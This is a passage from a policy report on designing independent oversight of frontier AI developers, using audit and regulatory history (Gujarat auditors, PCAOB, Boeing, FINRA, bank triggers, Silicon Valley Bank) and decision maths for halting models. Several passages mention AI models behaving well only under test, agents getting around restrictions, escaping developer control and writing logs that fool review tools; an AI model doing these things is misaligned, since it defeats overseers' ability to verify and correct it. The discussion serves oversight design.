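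The Volkswagen case suggests that an overseer should rely less on staged tests and more on random samples of what models do in real work. If a model behaves well only under test, logs of its ordinary use should show the difference. Sampling works best for behaviour that occurs fairly often. It can't replace tests for rare and extreme dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, because an overseer can't wait for those to appear in the logs.

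Checking what a developer reports also requires logs that nobody has altered. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article about the FRONTIER Act bill, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. One cheap safeguard is for the developer to send the overseer a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that doesn't disclose their contents. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the logs no longer match the code. The code cannot reveal an event that the developer never logged, so the overseer would still have to compare the logs with independent records of computer use.

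### Rost's types of opacity

Rost argues that disclosure stops helping as systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. Rost distinguishes six types of opacity, each a reason why an overseer cannot see what it needs to see.

| Type | What stands in the way | Rost's example | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps information secret | Sentencing software protected as a trade secret | Yes |
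| Complexity | There is more to review than the overseer can manage | The US drug regulator's more than 1,250 authorised AI medical devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn broad legal terms into technical rules without democratic debate | The EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nobody has a method for measuring what matters | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects evaluation and changes its behaviour | Model tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | No |
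| Self-referential | The developer sets the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results | Voluntary commitments by frontier developers | No |

A court could order the owner of the sentencing software to reveal its formula, and any statistician could then check it. But an evaluator might have a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and all its training logs and still be unable to predict how the model will behave in use. Rost concludes that the deciding factor is whether the overseen party can adapt to disclosure or controls how others interpret it.

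The paper bases this argument on ratings of six existing oversight arrangements. Rost graded each on six criteria, including accountability and how well outsiders can correct or stop a system. The results fit the argument only loosely. Voluntary commitments had problems on all six criteria and the UK institute on four, but sentencing software and the EU AI Act each had problems on three, and medical devices on only one. The sixth arrangement, nuclear safeguards, served as a comparison. The paper acknowledges that little of the pattern remains without the voluntary commitments.

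Rost was the only rater and also designed the criteria, so another analyst might grade the borderline cases differently. The sample also cannot separate a system's capability from the quality of the institution that oversees it. The US drug regulator has decades of experience and can order recalls, while the voluntary commitments are recent and no outside body can enforce them. Rost says ranking the cases by the maturity of their institutions would explain the results about as well, and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

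The Volkswagen case also counts against a strict link between adversarial opacity and capability, because its software produced that opacity despite being far simpler than a language model. This fits Rost's narrower hypothesis that disclosure fails when a system or its owner adapts to being checked, however capable the system is. The claim that disclosure doesn't help against an adaptive system is too strong if disclosure includes records of real use. Message logs helped investigators work out what OpenAI's agents had done, even though the agents had been getting around their restrictions.

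A company that assesses its own work is hard to trust, whether it makes sentencing software or frontier models. This problem, called self-referential opacity, has little to do with how capable the model is, and the company can't fix it by publishing more of its own reports. Someone outside the company has to choose what to check and decide what the results mean.

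## Who does the checking, and who pays and appoints them

An outsider who chooses what to check may still have reasons to report what the company wants to hear. In most industries, the company being audited picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. The White House Accord lets AI developers do the same. The best evidence on how much this distorts audits comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

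### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to file yearly reports by outside auditors, whom the factories hire and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories in two industrial regions.

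The existing system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

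For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

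Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

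The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the other factories. This result is less certain than the one on honesty. The drop was mostly in water pollution, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report.

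The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else may have changed at the same time. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if factories still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats a fifth of the readings.

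An AI overseer could most easily copy the random repeat checks for tests of a model, if the developer keeps the same version available. Judgements about whether a company's safety culture is sound are harder to repeat. The experiment also did not test a central pool funded by the industry, because its pool held money raised for the study.

### Enron and the audit regulator

A similar failure happened in American financial auditing. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December, shortly after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by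 almost $600 million.

Until 2002, the large accounting firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review around the time Enron collapsed. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that inspects and disciplines auditors. Public companies and brokers pay for it through a mandatory fee. The law also limited the other services auditors may sell to their clients, and it required a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, to choose the auditor.

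Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The American reform therefore mainly added the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat checks.

Inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that barred American inspectors. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's controls.

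The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms, the share was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. These figures do not show how common bad audits are overall, because inspectors choose most audits by risk, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong.

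The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) treats the falling rates as real progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is more sceptical. It gives a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the latest drop, and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the board's budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the final reports on the four firms were dated up to nine weeks apart. This might mean that the board removed some findings on appeal, though the article describes this as speculation.

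Other figures are consistent with the regulator having become weaker, but don't prove it. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Inspectors still find faults, though. Thomson Reuters reports fault rates of 34% and 33% for BDO and Grant Thornton, two smaller firms, and Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts the rate for audits of brokerage firms at 66%. Outsiders could judge the drop much better if the PCAOB published how many draft findings it withdrew and why, but the law keeps the process confidential. A founder of an AI overseer could require it to publish such a count from the start.

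### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A regulator with too few engineers can also let a manufacturer's employees do some of its checking. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has done this for decades. Boeing employees approved parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

The 737 MAX went through this process. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the plane appeared to be climbing too steeply. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

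An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 staff to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know this. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing had failed to pass on safety concerns. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived potential undue pressure.

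The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves each representative and gives them advisers on its own staff whom they can speak to directly. Managers who interfere with a representative's work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical system, it must check assumptions about how pilots will react.

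The representatives still depend on Boeing despite these changes. In February 2024, an expert panel that the same law required reported that Boeing could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and furloughs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. That was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence of how well the new rules on design approval work.

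American airlines became very safe while the FAA was delegating safety checks to manufacturers' employees, so the practice is not always reckless. It worked badly on the 737 MAX because the FAA's own staff did not know enough to see which decisions they should have kept. Internal teams under the White House Accord are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives were, because they don't act for any regulator. If an AI overseer relies on a developer's staff, it should have a say in who is appointed and dismissed, and it needs enough experts of its own to repeat part of their work.

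### Securities self-regulation from 1934 to FINRA

An industry can also pay for a shared overseer, called a self-regulatory organisation, which makes and enforces rules for its members under a public regulator. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left American stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, as chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

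In 1975, Congress took back much of this freedom by giving the SEC more power over the organisations' rules and disciplinary decisions. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes the shift as self-regulation gradually becoming federal administration.

The NASD failed again in the 1990s. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found in 1994 that dealers on Nasdaq, the market the NASD ran, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many large stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers. The NASD then separated regulation from running the market and gave public members a majority on its board. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

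FINRA has also missed large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that its staff had received several credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford years before his roughly $7 billion scheme collapsed. The SEC, a public agency, had suspected him since 1997 and also failed to stop him in time, so the case does not show that public oversight would have worked better.

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, made up of ten from the industry, the chief executive, and 11 to 14 public members (FINRA, *Election Notice*, 2026). FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, which would undo the reform of 1996 (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). It is also inspecting some firms every six years instead of every four (FinTech Global, *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*). At a House hearing in March, an investor advocate called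 FINRA's wider revision of its rules a path to appeasing the industry (ThinkAdvisor, *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*, 2026).

At the same time, the SEC proposed in November 2026 to take over running the main database for tracking trades, because 29 self-regulatory organisations had found it hard to manage together, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. So the balance between industry and government has kept moving for 90 years, and founders who copy FINRA's present structure should not expect the balance in it to stay fixed.

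### A FINRA for AI

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Mark Thomas proposed an AI regulator modeled on FINRA in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for a body under the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the body's funding and tests and the SEC's exact role were still unclear.

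Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argues that testing must change as fast as the models do. The standards body he proposes would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model and update its evaluations perhaps every quarter. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body needs excellent staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

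He does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough, or by when. Until someone made that decision, a company could withdraw from a review that was going badly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the general form but list five questions that such proposals leave open.

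| Question | The difficulty | The authors' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would fund their own evaluators, as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before 2008 | Keep AI companies' money out of writing the safety standards; spend it on shared testing tools; leave evaluations to public-interest institutions |
| National security | Findings could be secret in themselves, and the body would attract spies | A small cleared group in the intelligence community; separate public, company and classified findings from the first day |
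| Legitimacy | Allied countries and the public may distrust an American body that the industry funds | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups; protected money for studying effects on rights |
| Access and talent | Companies grant access one release at a time and employ most of the experts | Agreements over several years that tie funding to model access; stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest |
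| Measurement | Benchmarks become too easy, and a certificate soon goes out of date | Certify procedures and continuous monitoring; describe early results as provisional |

Tying funding to access is probably the most useful proposal, because a company could then not quietly end one while keeping the credit for the other. The arrangement should also cover models that a company uses only internally, as proposed. Keeping industry money out of the standards would remove one source of pressure but create another, because a neutral funder could also withdraw its money.

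An AI body would also have fewer members than FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms and can risk offending one of them. It might have six, and if they paid equal shares, losing one would cost it a sixth of its budget. Their contributions would therefore have to be compulsory and beyond any single company's control.

Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the Constitution allows Congress to let private bodies assist a regulator only if public officials keep the final authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court decided at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that blocked a release would face the same problem, and the reviews needed to satisfy the courts would slow it down, which would weaken the main argument for making it private.

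Frazier would instead charter several specialised evaluators, each under an existing agency. One for cyber risks could answer to the government's cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks to the health department. Private bodies would test and audit, while the agencies would decide whether to punish a developer or stop a release. This division is sensible, and Hassabis's body could adopt it too. But it isn't obvious which agency would handle a model that evades its developer's control. Developers might also look for the most lenient evaluator. Frazier acknowledges this danger and hopes to limit it with a common federal minimum standard.

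In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026), Steele accepts self-regulation only as part of a larger system and warns against rules that protect a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would help most start-ups, but a new company that reached the frontier would have to pass tests its rivals had helped design.

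The history of FINRA and the NASD supports Steele's view more than it supports a free-standing industry body. The NASD gave the public a majority on its board only after the SEC punished it, and the SEC could punish it because it had its own investigators and legal powers. An AI body would need a similar public supervisor. The SEC has the legal experience, but it has never had to judge whether a model is dangerous.

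### Licensed private overseers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark developed a more competitive design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private companies as overseers to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire an overseer, and the government would revoke the licence of any overseer that failed. Competition between overseers is meant to produce cheaper and better methods.

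They might also compete to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors had licences too, and lost little by filing false reports. A simple calculation shows why AI could be worse. Suppose that an overseer has *n* clients of equal value and discovers a serious fault at one of them. If it reports the fault, the client leaves and it keeps *n* − 1. If it hides the fault, it keeps all *n* unless the government repeats the check, which happens with probability *b* and costs it the licence. Hiding the fault leaves it with (1 − *b*)*n* clients on average. Honesty pays only if

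*n* − 1 > (1 − *b*)*n*, which means *b* > 1/*n*

An audit team with 15 factories as clients would report honestly if the government rechecked more than 7% of its work. If the team's clients were three frontier developers, the government would have to recheck more than a third. If the government assigned overseers to developers, overseers would not lose business by reporting honestly, and a low rate of rechecking would be enough. The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which keep many auditors honest, and bribes, which could make them less honest.

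California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, follows the licensing idea. The attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also reduce the pressure from courts, so a lenient certifier could leave the public worse off than no certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors.

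From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year. Tam's *United States* discusses this requirement alongside several federal audit bills that have not become law. The fixed interval improves on the Accord, which has none. But a compliance audit normally checks whether a company does what the law and its own plans require. A developer with a weak plan could pass, so the state would still need someone to test the models.

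### Staff, pay and budgets

All of these designs need people who can judge a frontier model, and most people with that skill work for developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies in the field, said in 2025 that it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart started in 2024 with $10 million from Congress. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that rate, the UK institute's annual budget would pay for stock awards for about 60 employees.

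The main American federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, but some researchers accept lower pay for public work, and the British institute has hired people from leading laboratories. An overseer doesn't need as many staff as a developer, because checking a result usually takes fewer people than producing it. But it has to keep enough experts to notice when a developer's explanation is wrong.

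A compulsory fee can close part of the gap. The PCAOB still collects $306 million a year after a cut of 18.4%, according to Canadian Accountant. That is more than three times the British institute's budget. The same cuts roughly halved its board members' salaries, so industry funding did not protect their pay from the SEC. A mandate could set the fee by formula, for instance as a share of what each developer spends on computing, and let the overseer set salaries within that total.

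Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers lend engineers to build shared testing tools. This would help a new body start quickly. But the engineers should not evaluate their own employer's models, and should probably wait some time before evaluating a competitor's.

### AI tools as reviewers

Overseers also use AI to read what their staff cannot. FINRA uses it in dozens of areas, including market surveillance and summaries of customer complaints, as its technology chief, Steve Randich, explains in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He expects the tools to make FINRA more effective with the same number of staff, but he gave no figures for how many violations they find or miss.

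A mediocre AI tool can still be valuable if faults are rare. Suppose that ten of 100,000 records show a serious fault, and that the overseer's staff have time to read 300 records and notice 90% of the faults they see. If they choose the records at random, they have about a 3% chance of finding at least one fault. Suppose instead that an AI tool reads all the records first and flags half of the faulty ones and, by mistake, 1% of the sound ones. The staff then receive about 1,005 flagged records, five of them faulty. If they read 300 of these at random, their chance of finding at least one fault rises to about 79%.

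This advantage depends on the tool's mistakes being largely unrelated. A tool that fails to recognise one kind of deception will miss it every time, however many records it checks. The risk is greatest if the overseer uses a model from the developer under review, because that model may share the weaknesses of the models it reviews. An agent that writes its own logs could also learn to describe its actions in ways that the tool accepts.

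METR and Redwood Research noticed that the AI agents they used at OpenAI had weak judgement. Overseers can measure such a weakness with the method from Gujarat. Human experts would reread a random sample of the records that an AI tool had passed, and staff would plant faulty records to test whether the tool caught them. If the tool's error rate rose, overseers would know to trust it less before relying on it in a decision about a release.

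## How findings become decisions

When an overseer's staff find a serious fault in a model, nothing changes until someone decides what to do about it. The board committee that receives audit reports under the White House Accord, for example, has no rule for deciding whether a release must be delayed. A procedure for turning findings into decisions has to settle seven questions.

| Matter | Question | Likely result if the mandate leaves it open |
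|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event or measurement obliges someone to decide? | Warnings pile up |
| Evidence | What must staff show, and how sure must they be? | Staff keep collecting more |
| Decision-maker | Which person or body decides? | Each office waits for another |
| Voting rule | How many of the deciders must agree? | One reluctant member can block action |
| Deadline | How long may the decision take? | The decision comes after the harm |
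| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive? | Doubt favours whoever holds the information |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts? | The developer carries on |

The default often determines the outcome, because doing nothing is easy. If nobody acts, the release of a high-risk system goes ahead under the Accord but has to wait under Jayapal's proposed charters.

### When a halt is worth its cost

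Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to halt a model. A halt costs *C*, which includes the developer's lost revenue and whatever users lose by going without the model. If the model keeps running, it does harm *L* with probability *p*, so letting it run costs *pL* on average. The overseer should halt the model when

*pL* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*L*

If a halt costs $200 million and the possible harm is $50 billion, halting is justified when the chance of harm exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. An overseer who thinks the chance is 1% should therefore halt the model. About 99 out of 100 such halts would look unnecessary afterwards, so an overseer who follows this rule needs some protection from critics who judge only by results.

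The rule assumes that a halt prevents the harm completely. If a halt works only half the time, perhaps because someone has already stolen a copy of the model, the threshold doubles to 0.8%. A halt that just delays the harm is worth little unless someone uses the time to repair the model.

A developer would set a higher threshold for halting than the overseer would, even if they agreed on every fact. Suppose the harm would cause $50 billion in damages, but the developer would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, so other people would bear the remaining $48 billion. If the developer bears the whole $0.2 billion cost of the halt, it gains from halting only when the probability of harm, *p*, is above 0.2/2, or 10%. Society gains when *p* is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. For any probability between 0.4% and 10%, the halt is good for society and bad for the company. This is the main reason for giving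 the decision to someone outside the company.

### When nobody knows the probability

No one has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe, because there is no record of similar cases to count. The stopping rule only requires the overseer to judge whether that chance is above or below the threshold *p*. One way to do this is to break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. If an overseer estimates a 10% chance that a model will try to escape its developer's control, a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% chance that an escape does $50 billion of harm, the product is 0.1% and the model can keep running. But if each true probability is twice the estimate, the product is 0.8% and the overseer should have halted the model. Such estimates are most useful when the product is far from the threshold.

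When experts disagree, the result can also depend on how the overseer combines their views. Suppose that four of five experts put the probability at 0.1% and the fifth puts it at 2%. They would vote four to one to let the model run, but their average estimate is 0.48%, which is above the threshold. If the overseer trusts all five equally, it should use the average, because the stopping rule depends on expected harm and a majority vote ignores how worried the minority is. But averaging lets one expert who says 3% force a halt even if the other four say zero. An overseer that averages should therefore make experts write down their reasons, and should check how well they have predicted smaller incidents.

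Pausing briefly to find out more is often better than either halting the model or letting it run. Suppose a week's pause costs $10 million and lets testers establish for certain whether the model is dangerous. If *p* is 0.3%, running the model costs $150 million on average and a full halt costs $200 million. The pause costs $10 million plus a 0.3% chance of needing the full halt afterwards, or $10.6 million on average. If *k* is the cost of the pause, pausing is better than running the model when *p*(*L* − *C*) > *k*, which here means when *p* is above about 0.02%. If the tests would reveal only half of all dangers, that threshold rises to 0.04%, still a tenth of the threshold for a full halt.

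A mandate could therefore require much less evidence for a short pause than for a long halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar, with a fast right of appeal and a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. The limit on extensions matters because twenty short pauses are as burdensome as the long halt.

Some decision theorists would avoid probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who don't know the odds could choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Halting a harmless model wastes $200 million, while failing to halt a dangerous one costs $49.8 billion more than a halt would, so overseers following Savage's rule would always halt. But they would also have to halt every model for which someone could imagine a large enough disaster, however far-fetched, including models that might prevent disasters. Most overseers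 will want some evidence of danger first, and the mandate has to specify how much and from whom.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when the burden of proof shifts without a formal decision. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching in unusually cold weather. They suspected that rubber seals would fail but had too little data to prove it. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, whereas reviews normally required proof that it was safe.

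### How many reviewers must agree

A mandate that names several deciders must also settle how to combine their judgements. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares organisations whose reviewers sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. A project needs every reviewer's approval in what they call a hierarchy, but only one reviewer's approval in a polyarchy. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees that decide by vote.

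Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently. Two reviewers would then both pass 81% of safe models (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of unsafe ones (0.2 × 0.2). At least one of them would pass 99% of safe models (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 36% of unsafe ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

| Who must approve a release | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
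|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% |

With two reviewers, a founder has to trade one kind of error for the other. Compared with letting either reviewer approve, requiring both blocks another 18% of safe models and stops another 32% of unsafe ones. If a share *u* of models is unsafe, requiring both is better when

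0.32*uL* > 0.18(1 − *u*)*C*

If blocking a safe model loses $200 million and releasing an unsafe one loses $50 billion, requiring both reviewers to approve is the better choice whenever more than about 0.22% of models are unsafe. When the possible harm is much smaller, as with an ordinary software update, it may be better to let either reviewer approve. Adding a third reviewer eases this trade-off, because a two-out-of-three vote blocks fewer safe models and releases fewer unsafe ones than a single reviewer would.

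All these figures assume that the reviewers are independent. If both rely on the same tests, a model that recognises those tests will fool both. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's judgement half of the time, the pair passes 12% of unsafe models instead of 4%. The calculation also assumes that each reviewer's accuracy is fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know a colleague will check too. An overseer gains more from a second reviewer who uses different methods and writes down a conclusion before seeing the first one's.

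Requiring consensus protects whatever happens by default, so a founder also has to notice whether the reviewers are voting to release a model or to stop it. If both must approve a release, either can prevent it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a controller asks each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. But if both reviewers must agree to halt a model that is already running, either can keep it running. If four offices must all agree before an overseer acts, and each independently supports justified action 80% of the time, the overseer takes only 41% of the actions it should.

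### Fixed triggers in American banking

A founder who doubts that officials will act in time can set a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to act when it is met. The United States has tested this idea in banking for more than three decades. After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how regulators had treated troubled banks. Its 1991 report, *Bank Supervision*, found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

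In December 1991, Congress adopted a version of this called prompt corrective action. The U.S. Code sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that falls below the required minimum has to submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and its regulator generally has to respond within another 60. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not let its total assets grow from one quarter to the next or enter new lines of business. If its capital falls much further, the regulator has to take at least one step from a list that includes forcing the bank to sell shares and dismissing its directors.

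The restrictions on growth are a well-designed default. They apply automatically, so a bank that delays its plan hurts only itself. When a bank has almost no capital left, the law gives regulators 90 days to appoint a receiver or document why another course would be better. A parallel rule in the U.S. Code gives the credit union regulator 90 days to act in the same situation.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test. More than 300 banks failed, at a cost of almost $60 billion to the fund that insures deposits. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through the process. In a separate review (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011), the inspectors general of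 the banking agencies concluded that regulators had applied the law properly, and attributed its disappointing results to its reliance on capital and to the sudden downturn.

Capital was a poor trigger because a bank's loans, earnings or management usually go wrong first, and by the time the losses reach its capital the bank may be beyond rescue. GAO found that measures of asset quality and liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash) helped predict failure. Regulators were also free to act before the trigger, and more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year. In many cases the regulators still took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed.

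These findings don't show that prompt corrective action was useless, because GAO studied banks that failed and so left out any that raised capital in time because they feared the restrictions. Regulators told GAO that the law encouraged banks to do this and made closures more orderly. Still, one of the law's main goals was to prevent large losses to the insurance fund, and it failed to do so. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional, earlier triggers. Regulators raised the required capital levels in 2013, but as of June 2015 they were still considering triggers based on measures other than capital.

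### Silicon Valley Bank and the cost of consensus

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most deposits were too large to be fully insured by the government, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

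The bank still had enough capital on paper to avoid prompt corrective action, so intervention was at its supervisors' discretion. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published an unusually frank review of its own work. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, so its supervisors had plenty of information. They had issued six of the findings, all about liquidity, in November 2021, 16 months before the run.

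Their ratings changed much more slowly. In the autumn of 2021 a new supervisory team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. Officials decided they lacked the support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022, after three more findings on the board, risk management and internal audit. It created a presumption that supervisors would seek an enforcement agreement, a document listing what the bank had to fix. Staff from the Federal Reserve's San Francisco branch, two divisions in Washington and the Californian regulator all helped draft it. They had spent more than seven months on it when the bank failed, and they never delivered it.

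The review describes the approach as too deliberative, with staff who kept gathering evidence in a culture of consensus. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this. According to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision, many interviewees thought the burden of proof had moved from the banks to the supervisors, much as it had moved to the engineers before the Challenger launch.

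Even a fixed rule did not force anyone to act. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which broke a federal regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate correction. Both the bank and its supervisors described the shortfall as "operational", and no demand followed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that rules in general shift discretion to defining, measuring and verifying the trigger for action, rather than removing it.

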